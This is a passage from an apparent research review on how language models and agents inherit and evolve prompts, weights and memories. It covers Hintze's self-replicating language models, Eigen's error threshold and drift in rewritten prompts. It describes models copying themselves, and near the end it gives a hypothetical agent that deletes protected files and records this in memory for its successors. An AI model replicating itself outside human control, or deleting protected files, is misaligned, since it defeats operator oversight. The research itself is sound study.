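Models have also done badly at combining parents in a different task, finding a formula that fits a set of data. Li (2026), in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, made 75 attempts at such problems under each of several procedures, with 100 calls to a DeepSeek model per attempt. Independent proposals and revisions of earlier good formulas each succeeded in 16 attempts. Instructing the model to combine the best parts of several parents succeeded in only 11, although 98.7% of the proposals were valid formulas. Useful terms survived only weakly from one generation to the next.

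Li then had software collect the terms from independent proposals, add some standard ones, and search for the combination that fitted best. This solved 50. As with appended rules, the inherited material stayed intact and the model did not have to combine it. The model deserves only limited credit, however, because the same search solved 35 using the standard terms alone. A formula's terms are also easier to separate and recombine than a prompt's instructions.

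Rewriting works much better when there is one parent and something definite to preserve. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran 1,750 attempts to improve prompts or short programs by showing a model their mistakes. The model revised either the original version every time or the best version so far. Revising the best version raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points over seven tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, and 22 points over five tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5. Revising the best version when shown only four mistakes also beat revising the original with a summary of all its mistakes.

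In most of these tasks, the model could learn certain rules or category names only from feedback. Yang and Shi acknowledge that this favours methods that accumulate rules. The revised prompts did not always keep such facts unless the model was told to include them. In a task of sorting bank customers' questions into twelve categories, adding one sentence that told the model to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt raised accuracy from 37% to 86%. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 6 points when the original prompt already listed all the categories. A negotiating style is harder to carry over than a category name, which is either in the new prompt or not, because a paraphrase can lose the style and still read much like the original.

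### Scores inherited by Mendelian rules

*Genomebook* (Corpas, 2026) uses only software to combine the parents' traits. Twenty founding agents, based on historical figures such as Albert Einstein and Marie Curie, have scores between 0 and 1 for 26 traits, including leadership and curiosity. The software converts each founder's scores into a genome with 60 positions and two gene variants, or alleles, at each. An offspring receives one allele per position at random from each parent, as in Mendelian inheritance, with occasional mutations. Over eight generations this produced a total of 626 agents, which wrote 792 posts on a forum.

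Corpas reports that the average leadership score rose from 0.525 to 0.710, while obsessive focus, which reduced fitness, fell from 0.775 to 0.601. In repeated simulations, a version without genetics showed no such trends. He concludes that the genetic design gives agent behaviour a heritable basis that people can inspect.

These trends are changes in trait scores. According to the documentation of ClawBio, the software behind Genomebook, the program calculates an offspring's scores from its alleles, not from observing the agent. According to ClawBio's description of the matching step, it chooses mates by genetic diversity, trait scores and the risk of invented diseases, so nothing an agent writes affects whether it reproduces. Founders' scores also lose detail when ClawBio converts them into alleles. For traits whose alleles simply add up, every founder with a score above 0.66 gets the same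 alleles, so founders at 0.70 and 0.95 have identical genes for that trait.

The results therefore show that software can transmit scores by rules its designer wrote. Whether behaviour is heritable depends on how strongly the scores affect what the agents do. Suppose leadership scores are perfectly heritable but explain only 1% of the variation in how often agents take charge of a discussion. The slope of offspring behaviour on the parents' average behaviour would then be 0.01. The comparison without genetics can't show whether behaviour is heritable, because it also compares scores.

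Corpas also describes posts in which agents recognised their parents and grandparents by name, and a post in which a fifth-generation agent asked whether alleles determine what agents are. But each genome file lists the agent's parents, and an agent whose prompt mentions its parents or alleles can write about them without having inherited any tendency to do so. To learn whether leadership is heritable as a behaviour, researchers would have to put parents and offspring through the same situations many times, as Chong and colleagues did with their negotiators.

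## Language models that rebuild themselves from sampled text

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had small language models write out the text from which their successors were made, one sampled character at a time, so a chance error could pass to every later generation. In Genomebook, by contrast, software calculated the offspring's scores, and nothing an agent wrote was inherited. Hintze wanted to know whether language models can meet one common definition of life, a self-sustaining system capable of Darwinian evolution. The experiments also show how inheritance works when sampling affects the inherited text as well as the behaviour.

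### One text with two uses

Each model responds to a fixed opening phrase by writing a text that Hintze calls its genome. Software outside the model runs this text as a program that builds and trains a new network, and also gives the network the same text to learn. If the training works, the new network responds to the opening phrase by writing the text again, and the cycle repeats. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself that it both carries out and copies.

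The software treats every model alike and never edits a genome. It draws each character at temperature 1, so a model that has memorised its genome imperfectly sometimes writes a wrong character. These errors are the mutations, and unlike execution noise they are inherited, because the software builds each successor from the text its parent wrote. Hintze measures copying fidelity as the share of a model's offspring genomes that exactly match its own.

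Earlier neural networks also reproduced themselves. *Neural Network Quine* (2018) describes a network trained to output its own weights, which copied itself less well when it also had to do another task. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) trained networks both to copy their own genotype and to classify data. How well a network classified determined how many offspring it had. They let 1,000 of these networks evolve for 6,000 generations. Mutations came from copying errors, and the mutation rate also evolved.

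### Fatal and harmless errors

Hintze first followed a single line of descent from a genome of 1,791 characters. In each of three generations, the software sampled 20 offspring genomes from the current model. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 had wrong characters, and none could reproduce. Nearly all of the genome was program code, which a single wrong character can easily break. In one offspring, an error changed the name under which the program saved the new model, so the software could not find it.

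Copying fidelity was therefore about 72%, but all the genomes that reproduced were identical. With no inherited differences between parents, selection could only remove failures.

To test whether mutations can be inherited, Hintze added about 1,000 characters of comments, which the computer ignores when running a program. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.", and the program still worked. All 20 of that model's offspring had the same error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those models. The new models had learned the error as thoroughly as the rest of the text. Because the error had no effect on what the models did, this shows that text is inherited but doesn't show that a disposition is.

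### Selection for better copying

Selection needs mutations that change a model slightly without destroying it. Hintze so wrote a genome in which 48 lines together determined settings such as the new network's size and how fast it learned. An error in one of these lines altered a setting but could not break the program. Hintze deliberately chose poor starting values. Only about 5.5% of offspring were exact copies.

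A population of 100 models then evolved, each with a fixed compute budget of 40 units. Each model used part of its budget for its own training and the rest to produce offspring, at one unit each. The starting model used 15.6 units for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The software pooled all the offspring, including those that would fail, and picked 100 at random for the next generation. It did not score the models, so a model could gain an advantage only by using less computation for training or by producing more offspring that worked.

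Over 16 generations, average copying fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92%. The population came close to dying out first, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations:

| Model | Cost of its own training | Exact copies among its offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.6 | 2 of 24 |
| After the first mutation (a larger network) | 18.5 | 12 of 21 |
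| After the second mutation (faster learning) | 14.5 | 21 of 25 |

The first mutation made training use more resources, which reduced the number of offspring, but it spread because far more of them were exact copies. Hintze ran this population only once and had no neutral condition like the one in the market experiment. The evidence for selection is instead in the table, which shows that each mutation improved copying in the model that carried it and that both then spread to every survivor.

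Copying fidelity is an unusual trait to select because it affects how well offspring inherit every trait, including fidelity itself. Inaccurate copiers often fail to pass on their advantages, so later advantages became easier to keep as fidelity rose.

An earlier version of the experiment chose parents by how little training they needed, without checking whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. As in the token market, selection for low resource use had destroyed an ability that the selection rule didn't measure.

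### Content that selection ignored

Hintze next gave genomes content besides the code for reproduction. Running large populations for long takes a lot of compute, so these experiments followed single lineages. At each step, a few offspring competed and the best replaced the parent, even if the parent was better.

In one lineage, the genome included a controller for a simple game, written as a table of 64 letters. The player had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. A blind spot between the player's sensors made small and large blocks look the same in a single sensor reading, so good play required memory. The program that trained each new model was designed to vary these letters, and it changed about four per offspring. On average, 16 of 20 offspring were identical to their parent apart from these letters. Selection depended only on the game score.

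The starting controller handled 47.5% of the test blocks correctly, about as many as a random one. Within eight steps the lineage had passed 77.5%, the most a controller without memory can achieve, and at step 107 it reached 100%. Ordinary software that mutated the same table without a language model improved about as fast. The software computed the score directly from the letters, so the trait had no execution noise and the selected offspring always had the score its genome implied.

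The other two lineages carried content that did not affect their selection, which favoured efficient and reliable copying. One contained an abridged short story, Ambrose Bierce's *Moxon's Master*. Over 300 steps the story lost its title and letters from some of its words, and its meaning moved steadily away from the original. The other contained 100 facts as questions and answers, and its models also trained to answer the questions. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of the 100 lines, and the model answered 84 questions correctly instead of all 100.

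The story was under some selection. Two deletions shortened it from 2,141 characters to 1,282, so copying it took fewer resources, which was an advantage in that lineage. The altered facts are a clearer case of drift, and so is some damage in the lineage selected for the game. At step 2, a mutation in the game lineage doubled the resources needed to make a copy, but this did not count against it. At step 97, another mutation damaged the code that varied the controller, and the code could no longer write three of the twelve letters the controller used. Each result comes from a single lineage, so the rates of drift are only examples.

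### Inheriting weights instead of text

Training a new network in every generation is slow, so Hintze also tested models that pass on their weights. The model still writes a program, but the program now copies the model's weights with small random changes. The offspring inherits the changed weights and uses them to write its own program. A sampling error in the program can ruin one attempt at reproduction, but later generations do not inherit the faulty text. Sampling errors are therefore execution noise again, and mutations come from the changes to the weights.

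The task was the same block-catching game, and the starting model handled half of the test blocks correctly. Each additional block handled correctly raised a model's expected number of offspring by 20%. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Each model had 10,761 weights, of which about one changed per copy at the highest rate and about one per 31 copies at the lowest.

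| Chance that a given weight changes | Changed weights per copy | Average accuracy at the end | Highest accuracy of any population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57% | 65% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 59% | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 68% |

Accuracy rose a little at every mutation rate and then stalled, although the lineage with the controller in its text had reached 100% on the same game. The share of models able to reproduce fell from about 90% to 75% at the lowest rate and to 26% at the second highest. At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out.

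The failures came from mutations that affected the code and the controller together. Of the 2,030 characters a model had to write, 1,430 were code, so a weight change that altered the text was more likely to break the code than to improve the controller. The lineage that mastered the game had confined most of its variation to the controller.

Twelve populations at the highest rate survived in another way. Errors in what their models wrote turned the instruction that changed the weights into a comment, so the computer ignored it and copied the weights exactly. All twelve arrived at this change independently. Exact copying gives a model an advantage because none of its offspring suffer a fatal mutation, but its descendants also stop improving. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving no offspring to models identical to their parents, but all 80 populations run under that rule died out.

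Hintze reports this outcome only at the highest mutation rate, and the size of the advantage from switching off mutation helps explain why. A lineage that does so can at most save the offspring that a mutation would have harmed. About two thirds of copies had at least one changed weight at the highest rate, but only 3% did at the lowest. In a population of 100, a new variant with a 3% advantage usually disappears by chance. The mutation that switches off further mutation also arises less often when mutations are rare.

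### A child that copied the text better than the knowledge

The networks in these experiments had at most about 1.2 million parameters and had learned little beyond their own genomes. Hintze therefore tried the method on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters trained on about 36 trillion tokens. A model of this size cannot write a working genome, so Hintze first trained it to produce one. No genome could hold everything the model had learned, so the child, which started with random weights, learned from text sampled from its parent and from the parent's probabilities for each next token. It also trained on the genome at regular intervals.

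Hintze trained a series of children on between 25 million and 2 billion tokens each. The child trained on 2 billion tokens copied the genome well. Of 16 genomes sampled from it, 13 passed a test of whether they worked, and 11 of those were exact copies.

Its knowledge was much less complete. Hintze compared parent and child on seven standard tests, using the share of the parent's margin over chance that the child retained:

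recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance).

Recovery is the share of the parent's advantage over guessing that the child keeps. If guessing gives 25% and the parent scores 65%, a child that scores 39% has a recovery of 0.35. At 2 billion tokens, average recovery was 0.36, ranging from zero on a set of harder science questions to 0.78 on science questions with a supporting paragraph. The child answered 28 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with the parent's 79. It kept half of the facts on which the parent's confidence was highest and a quarter of the rest. On easy programming tasks, the child succeeded in 39% of attempts and the parent in 81%.

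We don't know how much of the gap more training would close. The curve that best fits the results levels off at a recovery of 0.41, but a straight line fits about as well. The difference between the child's predictions and the parent's does seem to approach a lower limit above zero, which suggests that some of the gap comes from the method. A child trained only on its parent's samples gets few examples of text the parent rarely writes. The child's most likely next token matched the parent's 71% of the time on the parent's own samples, but only 42% on answers to factual questions.

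The loss of knowledge from parent to child is a transmission bias. This is separate from whether differences in knowledge are heritable, which an experiment with one parent cannot show. Suppose every child kept 36% of its parent's score above chance. Differences between parents would shrink by the same factor, so the regression slope of child on parent would be 0.36 even if every genome were copied exactly and there were no execution noise. After two generations, only 13% of the original score above chance would remain.

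Hintze expects each further generation to lose knowledge but tested this very little. One of the children wrote a genome that produced a grandchild. The grandchild was trained on 100 million tokens and produced no working offspring. A child trained on the same amount of text from the original parent produced none either, so the short training is enough to explain the grandchild's failure.

### Whether perfect copying ends evolution

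Hintze argues that selection favours accurate copying, that a language model, unlike an organism, can copy itself perfectly, and that a lineage which does so stops evolving because it no longer produces variation. The main evidence is the twelve populations that switched off mutation.

A population of perfectly copied variants can still evolve by selection until one variant has replaced the others, as in the constructed example.

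New variants can also come from sources other than copying errors. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a report on the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, mentions AI systems that spread by being fine-tuned or recombined, and existing methods that improve prompts through repeated variation and selection. Copying in such a process can be perfect because the variation comes from a separate step. Hintze discusses one such possibility, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy on a collection of texts that it inherits and alters. He calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" and does not count it as Darwinian evolution. However, Lewontin's conditions do not depend on where variation comes from, so the process meets them if the altered texts are inherited and affect reproduction.

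The other part of the argument is that selection pushes mutation rates down. Hintze cites *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008), which studied self-copying computer programs in a simulated world. Over about 15,000 generations, populations adapted best with roughly 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When the rate could evolve, it fell far below that value and the populations ended up less fit. In direct competition, programs that never mutated drove out programs with the best long-term rate within 40 generations in all 50 runs. Harmful mutations reduce a lineage's offspring immediately, while useful ones may take a long time to appear.

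In the same paper, Clune and colleagues qualify this conclusion with results from simple environments, where they controlled how many harmful changes a program had to pass through before reaching a better design. When there were few or none, mutation rates evolved close to the best value. When there were more, evolving rates settled far too low in the long run, but programs that never mutated still took over in only 2 of 250 short contests, while programs with the best rate took over in 238. Selection against mutation therefore depends on how soon useful mutations appear.

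The best mutation rate also depends on whether the environment changes. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* explains that theory predicts lower mutation rates in constant environments, where a well-adapted population has little to gain from new variants. Populations left poorly adapted by a change could benefit from higher rates. In Hintze's experiments, the task never changed.

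Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025), in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, tested networks that generate the mutations for their own offspring and pass on their mutation rates. In one task, the networks had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. The researchers swapped the left and right controls at generation 600 and swapped them back at generation 1,000. Variation within the population increased soon after each swap, and the best networks regained a perfect score in all ten runs. In a walking task that stayed the same, variation fell sharply once a population had found a good solution.

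Two features of this design prevent the failures that Hintze saw. Some random noise always enters the offspring's weights, however low the inherited mutation rate, so a lineage can never switch mutation off and can raise its rate again later. The software also copies the parent exactly before adding changes, so a bad mutation can harm a network's performance without breaking the copying process. A lineage is therefore likely to end up copying itself perfectly if its only variation comes from its own errors, most of those errors are harmful, and the task stays the same. This does not mean that AI systems in general will stop evolving once they can copy themselves perfectly.

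### From tiny models to deployed agents

Capable models are far from reproducing in this way. Hintze asked other language models to write a genome of the kind used in the small experiments. Five of nine leading models and two of seven open-weight models succeeded. The smallest of these had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Even for Qwen3-0.6B, the best child took about two days on a data-centre processor, and Hintze estimates that 100 children trained on five times as much text would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. He considers tiny models a more immediate concern because they are cheap enough for someone to breed for a narrow harmful purpose.

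Deployed agents usually pass on prompts or memories, not weights. A model can introduce sampling errors when it rewrites this material, but most of it is ordinary language, in which a misspelt word rarely matters. The finding that every mutation was fatal is therefore weak evidence about prompts. A closer parallel is *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, in which Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let language models communicate only with themselves or each other. Without any retraining, the models tended towards prompts that make the receiving model write something similar to the prompt.

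The drift of unselected content is more relevant to agents. If a model repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and versions are selected only by task score, a rule that doesn't affect the score is no better protected than Bierce's story was. The rule might disappear much faster, because a model that rewrites a whole prompt can drop a sentence in one step.

The Qwen experiment is relevant to agents whose underlying model changes. A developer might replace an expensive model with a cheaper one trained on its outputs and keep the system prompt word for word. The new agent's behaviour could differ most from the old one's in situations that the old model's outputs rarely covered. Because the prompts would be identical, the developer would have to run both agents in those situations to detect the difference.

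## How much copying error selection can tolerate

If copies often lose what made their parent successful, selection may favour a configuration and still fail to keep it in the population. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be to prevent this. He was interested in self-replicating molecules at the origin of life, but his calculation depends only on the length of the inherited text, the rate of copying errors and the reproductive advantage of the best version.

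### Eigen's calculation

Suppose that the inherited material is a string of L symbols, such as the letters of an RNA molecule or the words of a prompt, and that copying gets each symbol wrong with probability u. The chance of an exact copy is then

Q = (1 − u)^L.

One string, the best type, reproduces faster than all the others. Krug (2002), in *Tempo and mode in quasispecies evolution*, defines its selective advantage as the ratio of its reproduction rate to theirs. Call this ratio σ, and let x be the best type's share of the population. If no other string mutates into the best type, its share in the next generation is

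x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x).

The numerator counts its exact copies, and the denominator counts everyone's offspring. While the best type is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so its share grows by a factor of σQ per generation. It can therefore persist only if σQ is greater than 1. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − u) is close to −u when u is small, gives

u < ln(σ) / L.

The error threshold is the highest rate of copying error that selection can tolerate. A string twice as long tolerates only half the error rate per symbol. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (Solé and De Domenico, 2025) reports that measured mutation rates in RNA viruses follow this pattern. The threshold leads to a puzzle about early life called Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying requires molecules that correct errors, but a string short enough to survive without them may be too short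 to encode them. The paradox does not arise for agents because the software that copies a prompt does not depend on anything written in the prompt.

Below the threshold, the best type's share settles at

x* = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1),

and the rest of the population consists of mutants. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, treats this as the ordinary balance between mutation, which adds harmful variants, and selection, which removes them. If a fraction U of copies mutate and mutants leave a fraction s fewer offspring, mutants make up U/s of the population at balance. Here U is 1 − Q and s is 1 − 1/σ, so the threshold is the point where U/s reaches 1 and only mutants remain.

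### What the calculation assumes

The derivation assumes that one string is the fittest and all the others are equally fit, that errors occur independently and at the same rate at every position, that mutants never change back into the fittest string, and that the population is too large for chance to matter.

Ignoring back mutation does little harm when strings are long and errors are random, because few errors would restore the original. It is riskier when a language model does the copying, because a model can alternate between two versions indefinitely, as happened in the chains of rewritten programs, and so keep restoring the original.

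In a finite population without back mutation, chance will eventually eliminate the best type even if the mutation rate is below the threshold. But as Musso and Feverati (2011) explain in *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, this takes several orders of magnitude longer on average once the rate drops below the threshold, so the formula is still useful.

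Musso and Feverati also found that populations can approach the threshold without any change in the error rate. They evolved populations of 300 simple programs for 50,000 generations. Programs competed in pairs, and the winner left two copies while the loser left none. Programs could grow by adding code, and the amount of code they used increased towards the maximum that selection could maintain. A prompt might approach a limit in the same way if a model keeps adding useful rules to it and copying introduces errors at a steady rate per word.

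### A 500-word prompt

A 500-word prompt that leaves 20% more offspring than its competitors has a σ of 1.2. Its error threshold is ln(1.2)/500, or about 0.00036 errors per word, which is one wrong word in roughly 2,700. At that rate, 83% of copies are still exact.

| Errors per word | Exact copies | Eventual share of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 95% | 71% |
| 0.0002 | 90% | 43% |
| 0.0003 | 86% | 16% |
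| 0.0004 | 82% | 0% |

Execution noise enters the formula only through σ. Testing agents more before copying them raises σ, so selection can tolerate more copying errors. In the constructed example, agents misbehaved in 2% of runs with the better prompt and 10% with the worse one. Suppose that the better prompt has 500 words and that any copying error turns it into the worse one. If the developer copies every agent that has one clean run, σ is 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, and selection tolerates only 0.00017 errors per word. If the developer requires 19 clean runs, σ is 1.09^19, or about 5, and the tolerable error rate is 19 times as high.

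In Hintze's first lineage of self-replicating models, 43 of 60 genomes, each 1,791 bytes long, were exact copies. If errors are independent, this implies an error rate of 1 − (43/60)^(1/1791), or about 0.00019 per byte. To persist among competitors, such a genome would need a reproductive advantage of at least a factor of 60/43, or about 1.4. Because the sample is small, the true requirement could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7.

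The errors were not independent. In one failed copy, four successive letters were wrong, which turned "offspring.model" into "ox.tering.model", so the rate of wrong bytes was probably higher than 0.00019. This does not change the required advantage, which depends only on the share of exact copies.

### Extinction and mutational meltdown

None of the mutants in that lineage could reproduce, so they could not displace the original, but a population like this can still die out. Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024), in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*, derive the condition for survival when every error is fatal. If each individual has σ offspring and then dies, the population is multiplied by σQ each generation, so it lasts only if σQ is at least 1.

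The formula is almost the same as Eigen's, but σ is now a number of offspring instead of a ratio between competitors. Above Eigen's threshold, mutants replace the best type, which is called error catastrophe, but the population can remain as large as before. When errors are fatal, too many of them make the population die out.

Velten and colleagues simulated individuals with two offspring each and an error rate of 1% per symbol. The approximate limit on length is ln(2)/0.01, or 69.3 symbols, yet their population with 69 symbols slowly declined. By the exact formula, each individual has an average of 2 × 0.99^69 error-free offspring, which is just below 1.

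In Hintze's first lineage, 20 sampled genomes per model yielded about 14 exact copies, far more than survival required. The deliberately poor copier in the later population experiment was much closer to the limit. Only 5.5% of its 24 offspring were exact copies, an average of 1.3, which helps explain why that population nearly died out.

Mutational meltdown is slower, and it can destroy a small population at an error rate that a large one would survive. The individuals with the fewest harmful mutations sometimes happen to leave no offspring. If back mutation is rare, the remaining population cannot easily return to so few harmful mutations. As harmful mutations accumulate, individuals leave fewer working offspring, the population shrinks, and further chance losses become more likely.

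Hintze uses this term for the populations of 100 models that inherited mutated weights. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, even though about a third of copies had no changed weights and a single working model could have been the parent of the whole next generation. Fatal errors in individual copies were therefore too rare to explain the extinctions, so damage must have built up over generations.

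Usage of these terms varies. Frank, for example, uses "mutational meltdown" for a calculation that leaves out chance, in which mutation reduces fitness by more than the maximum fitness available.

### Exact files and rewritten prompts

When software copies a prompt as a file, Q is 1, and every σ above 1 satisfies Eigen's condition. Execution noise can bring σ so close to 1 that selection is slow or chance decides the outcome, but it cannot cause an error catastrophe.

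When a model freely rewrites a prompt, Q, the chance of an exact copy, is close to zero for the wording. If one rewrite in a hundred matched its parent word for word, the best wording would need an advantage of 100 to persist. Pilgrim and colleagues had a model rewrite every new agent's prompt, and selection still raised accuracy in one of their markets. Selection acted on what the agents did, so the wording did not have to survive, and the threshold that matters here is the one for the trait.

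Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, derive such a threshold. A neutral mutation is one that leaves the trait unchanged. If Λ is the share of inexact copies that keep the trait, the trait persists when

Q + Λ(1 − Q) > 1/σ.

The left side is the chance that a copy keeps the trait, whether or not its wording changes. If no rewrite of the prompt with σ = 1.2 reproduces the wording exactly, Q is zero, and at least 83% of rewrites must preserve the behaviour.

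To measure Λ, a developer has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. For example, a rewrite might count as behaving the same if its accuracy over several hundred runs is within five percentage points of its parent's.

Many traits change by degrees, so a cut-off discards information. Frank instead compares the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation. When selection improves a trait and transmission degrades it, the trait improves overall only if the effect of selection is larger. He takes the idea from the biologist George Williams, who defined a gene as hereditary information that selection favours at several times the rate at which it changes by itself.

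Frank shows that this ratio changes. Selection has less to act on once it has removed most of the harmful variants, and the two terms become equal when the population reaches equilibrium. Equal terms can therefore occur while selection is keeping a good trait common, so they do not show that copying error has made selection ineffective.

### How much neutral changes help

A rewrite with many changes is less likely to keep a trait than one with a single change. Takeuchi and colleagues write λ for the share of single changes that are neutral, and assume that d changes are jointly neutral with probability λ^d. If λ is 0.9, one change leaves the trait intact 90% of the time, but ten changes do so only 35% of the time. Over the whole string, the chance of keeping the trait is [1 − (1 − λ)u]^L, and the tolerable error rate becomes approximately

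u < ln(σ) / [L(1 − λ)].

In the 500-word example, if 99% of single-word changes are neutral, the threshold rises from 0.00036 to 0.036 errors per word. A typical copy could then have 18 changed words. Almost no copy would be exact, but enough would behave like their parent for selection to preserve the behaviour.

According to an earlier formula, there was no limit on the error rate if λ was at least 1/σ. Takeuchi and colleagues point out that this formula counts every inexact copy as having only one change, whereas copies near the threshold often have several. They checked their own formula by simulating RNA molecules 76 letters long, with σ at 10. The trait was the shape a molecule folds into. With λ at about 0.4, the threshold was 5% errors per letter by their formula and between 4.5% and 4.8% in the simulations. Without neutral changes, the threshold would have been 3%.

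*Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* found a smaller benefit, with neutral mutations raising the threshold by only a few percent in its models. Both studies conclude that neutral mutations raise the threshold but do not remove it.

Changes that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. When Takeuchi and colleagues combined five such changes, up to 35% of the resulting molecules lost their shape. Similarly, if a prompt states an important rule twice, deleting either sentence may have no effect, but deleting both removes the rule. The simple formula still worked for RNA because molecules that kept their shape usually had few changes.

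Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, found that the share of single changes that are neutral is a good guide to how common neutral mutants are overall in RNA. An experimenter could measure that share for prompts by altering one word or sentence at a time and testing each resulting agent over many runs. But the changes a language model makes when it rewrites a prompt aren't independent. It may reword the entire prompt and preserve its meaning, in which case λ^d would greatly underestimate how many rewrites keep the behaviour. It may also omit the same important rule every time. Measuring Λ directly on complete rewrites avoids both problems.

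### Survival of the flattest

Prompts may differ in how often rewriting preserves their behaviour. Suppose prompt A leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as ordinary prompts, but only 60% of its rewrites keep its behaviour. Prompt B leaves 1.2 times as many, and 90% of its rewrites keep its behaviour. Their effective growth rates are 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 and 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so B spreads and A disappears. If software copied both prompts exactly, A would outcompete B.

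When copying errors are frequent, a robust type can outcompete a fitter but more fragile one. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. They picture fitness as height in a landscape where similar strings lie close together. The fragile type sits on a narrow peak, where almost any copying error lowers fitness, while the robust type occupies a lower but flatter area.

Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, argue that error catastrophe is an example of survival of the flattest, in which a slower-reproducing type wins because copying errors harm it less. In one of their models, the best type reproduces at a rate of 10 and all mutants at a rate of 2. A mutated mutant is still a mutant, so the mutants as a group lose almost nothing through copying errors and keep an effective rate of 2. The best type's effective rate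 is 10 times the fraction of its copies that are exact, so selection favours the mutants when that fraction falls below a fifth.

Many writers say instead that selection stops working beyond the threshold. If all mutants are equally fit and equally robust, the two descriptions predict the same result, because selection has no differences among mutants to act on. The predictions differ when some mutants copy more reliably than others. Tejero and colleagues varied this reliability and found that, beyond the threshold, the population moved towards the more robust strings, even though the threshold did not move.

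Selection can also increase robustness without a catastrophe. In the RNA simulations by Takeuchi and colleagues, the share of neutral changes rose from 0.31 to about 0.40 as the population evolved, although the fittest molecules all had the same shape and reproduced equally fast.

Repeated rewriting might similarly favour prompts that state a rule plainly over prompts whose effect depends on exact phrasing. That would be useful if the plain rule produced good behaviour. But the most robust prompt may be one that barely changes the model's default behaviour, because errors in copying it make little difference. If rewriting introduces enough errors, selection could favour such prompts over instructions that work better but seldom survive rewriting.

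### When the best type changes

So far, the best type has stayed the same, and perfect copying has been ideal. In a changing environment, copying can also be too accurate. *Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fitness-Landscapes* (Nilsson and Snoad, 1999) analyses a model in which the best string changes by one symbol every τ generations. Copying must make enough errors that a few individuals already carry the new best string when the change comes, but few enough that these individuals can multiply before the next change.

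For strings of 50 binary symbols, with σ at 5 and the best string changing every second generation, the error rate per symbol had to be between about 0.03% and 1.2%. If the best string had stayed the same, the upper limit would have been 3.2% and there would have been no lower limit.

For large σ, the lower limit on errors per symbol is approximately e^(−(σ − 1)τ). It falls quickly as changes become less frequent, because even a few suitable mutants then have time to take over. If (σ − 1)τ is 50, the limit is about 10^−22. This holds only for an unlimited population. In a population of 20 agents, a variant that appears once in 10^22 copies will not exist when it is needed, so the practical limit is much higher.

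If the environment changes too fast, a population cannot keep up at any error rate. Nilsson and Snoad calculated the smallest advantage the best string needs for a population to keep up. For strings of 500 binary symbols, it is 10.4 if the best string changes every generation, 2.0 if it changes every ten generations and 1.2 if it changes every fifty. By this estimate, the example prompt with σ at 1.2 could follow a change of one word about every fifty generations. Real prompts may need a larger advantage, because a word has many more alternatives than a binary symbol and the right change is harder to find, or a smaller one, because several wordings may work equally well.

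Exact file copying is below the lower limit because it produces no errors. If every agent has the same prompt and the task changes, there is no better prompt to select. A developer can create variants by altering some copies and leaving the rest exact. With σ at 1.2, the best prompt persists as long as fewer than one in six of its copies lose its behaviour, however much those copies are changed. The developer could rewrite one copy in ten from scratch and still keep the best prompt at 40% of the population. Spreading the same number of changed words evenly would alter 50 words in every copy, and the best prompt would survive only if most of those copies still behaved the same way.

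## Memory written by one agent and read by the next

Many agents keep a memory, which is text that they add to after each task and that later agents read. Suppose an agent has the better prompt from the constructed example and misbehaves in 2% of runs. In one run it deletes a protected file, the task goes smoothly, and it writes in its memory that deleting protected files saves time. A successor with the same prompt reads the note and deletes protected files in 30% of its runs. The parent's deletion was execution noise, but the note is now part of the successor's configuration, and anyone who copies the successor will copy the note too.

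This can't happen if software copies a memory file that the parent never adds to, because the file then works like a system prompt.

Biologists call inheritance "soft" or "Lamarckian" when it passes on variation induced by the environment. The idea was taboo in discussions of evolution for many years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems*. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) calls agents "Lamarckian machines" because an agent can write down a strategy that worked and a new agent can start with that knowledge.

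### How much inherited luck raises the slope

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows the effect on the resemblance between parent and offspring. As before, the parent's measured trait is Z = m + G + E, where G comes from its configuration and E from noise. Suppose that a fraction b of the parent's chance deviation enters the offspring's configuration. The offspring's trait is then

Z′ = m + G + bE + E′.

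Parent and offspring now have part of E in common as well as G, so their covariance is V_G + bV_E, and

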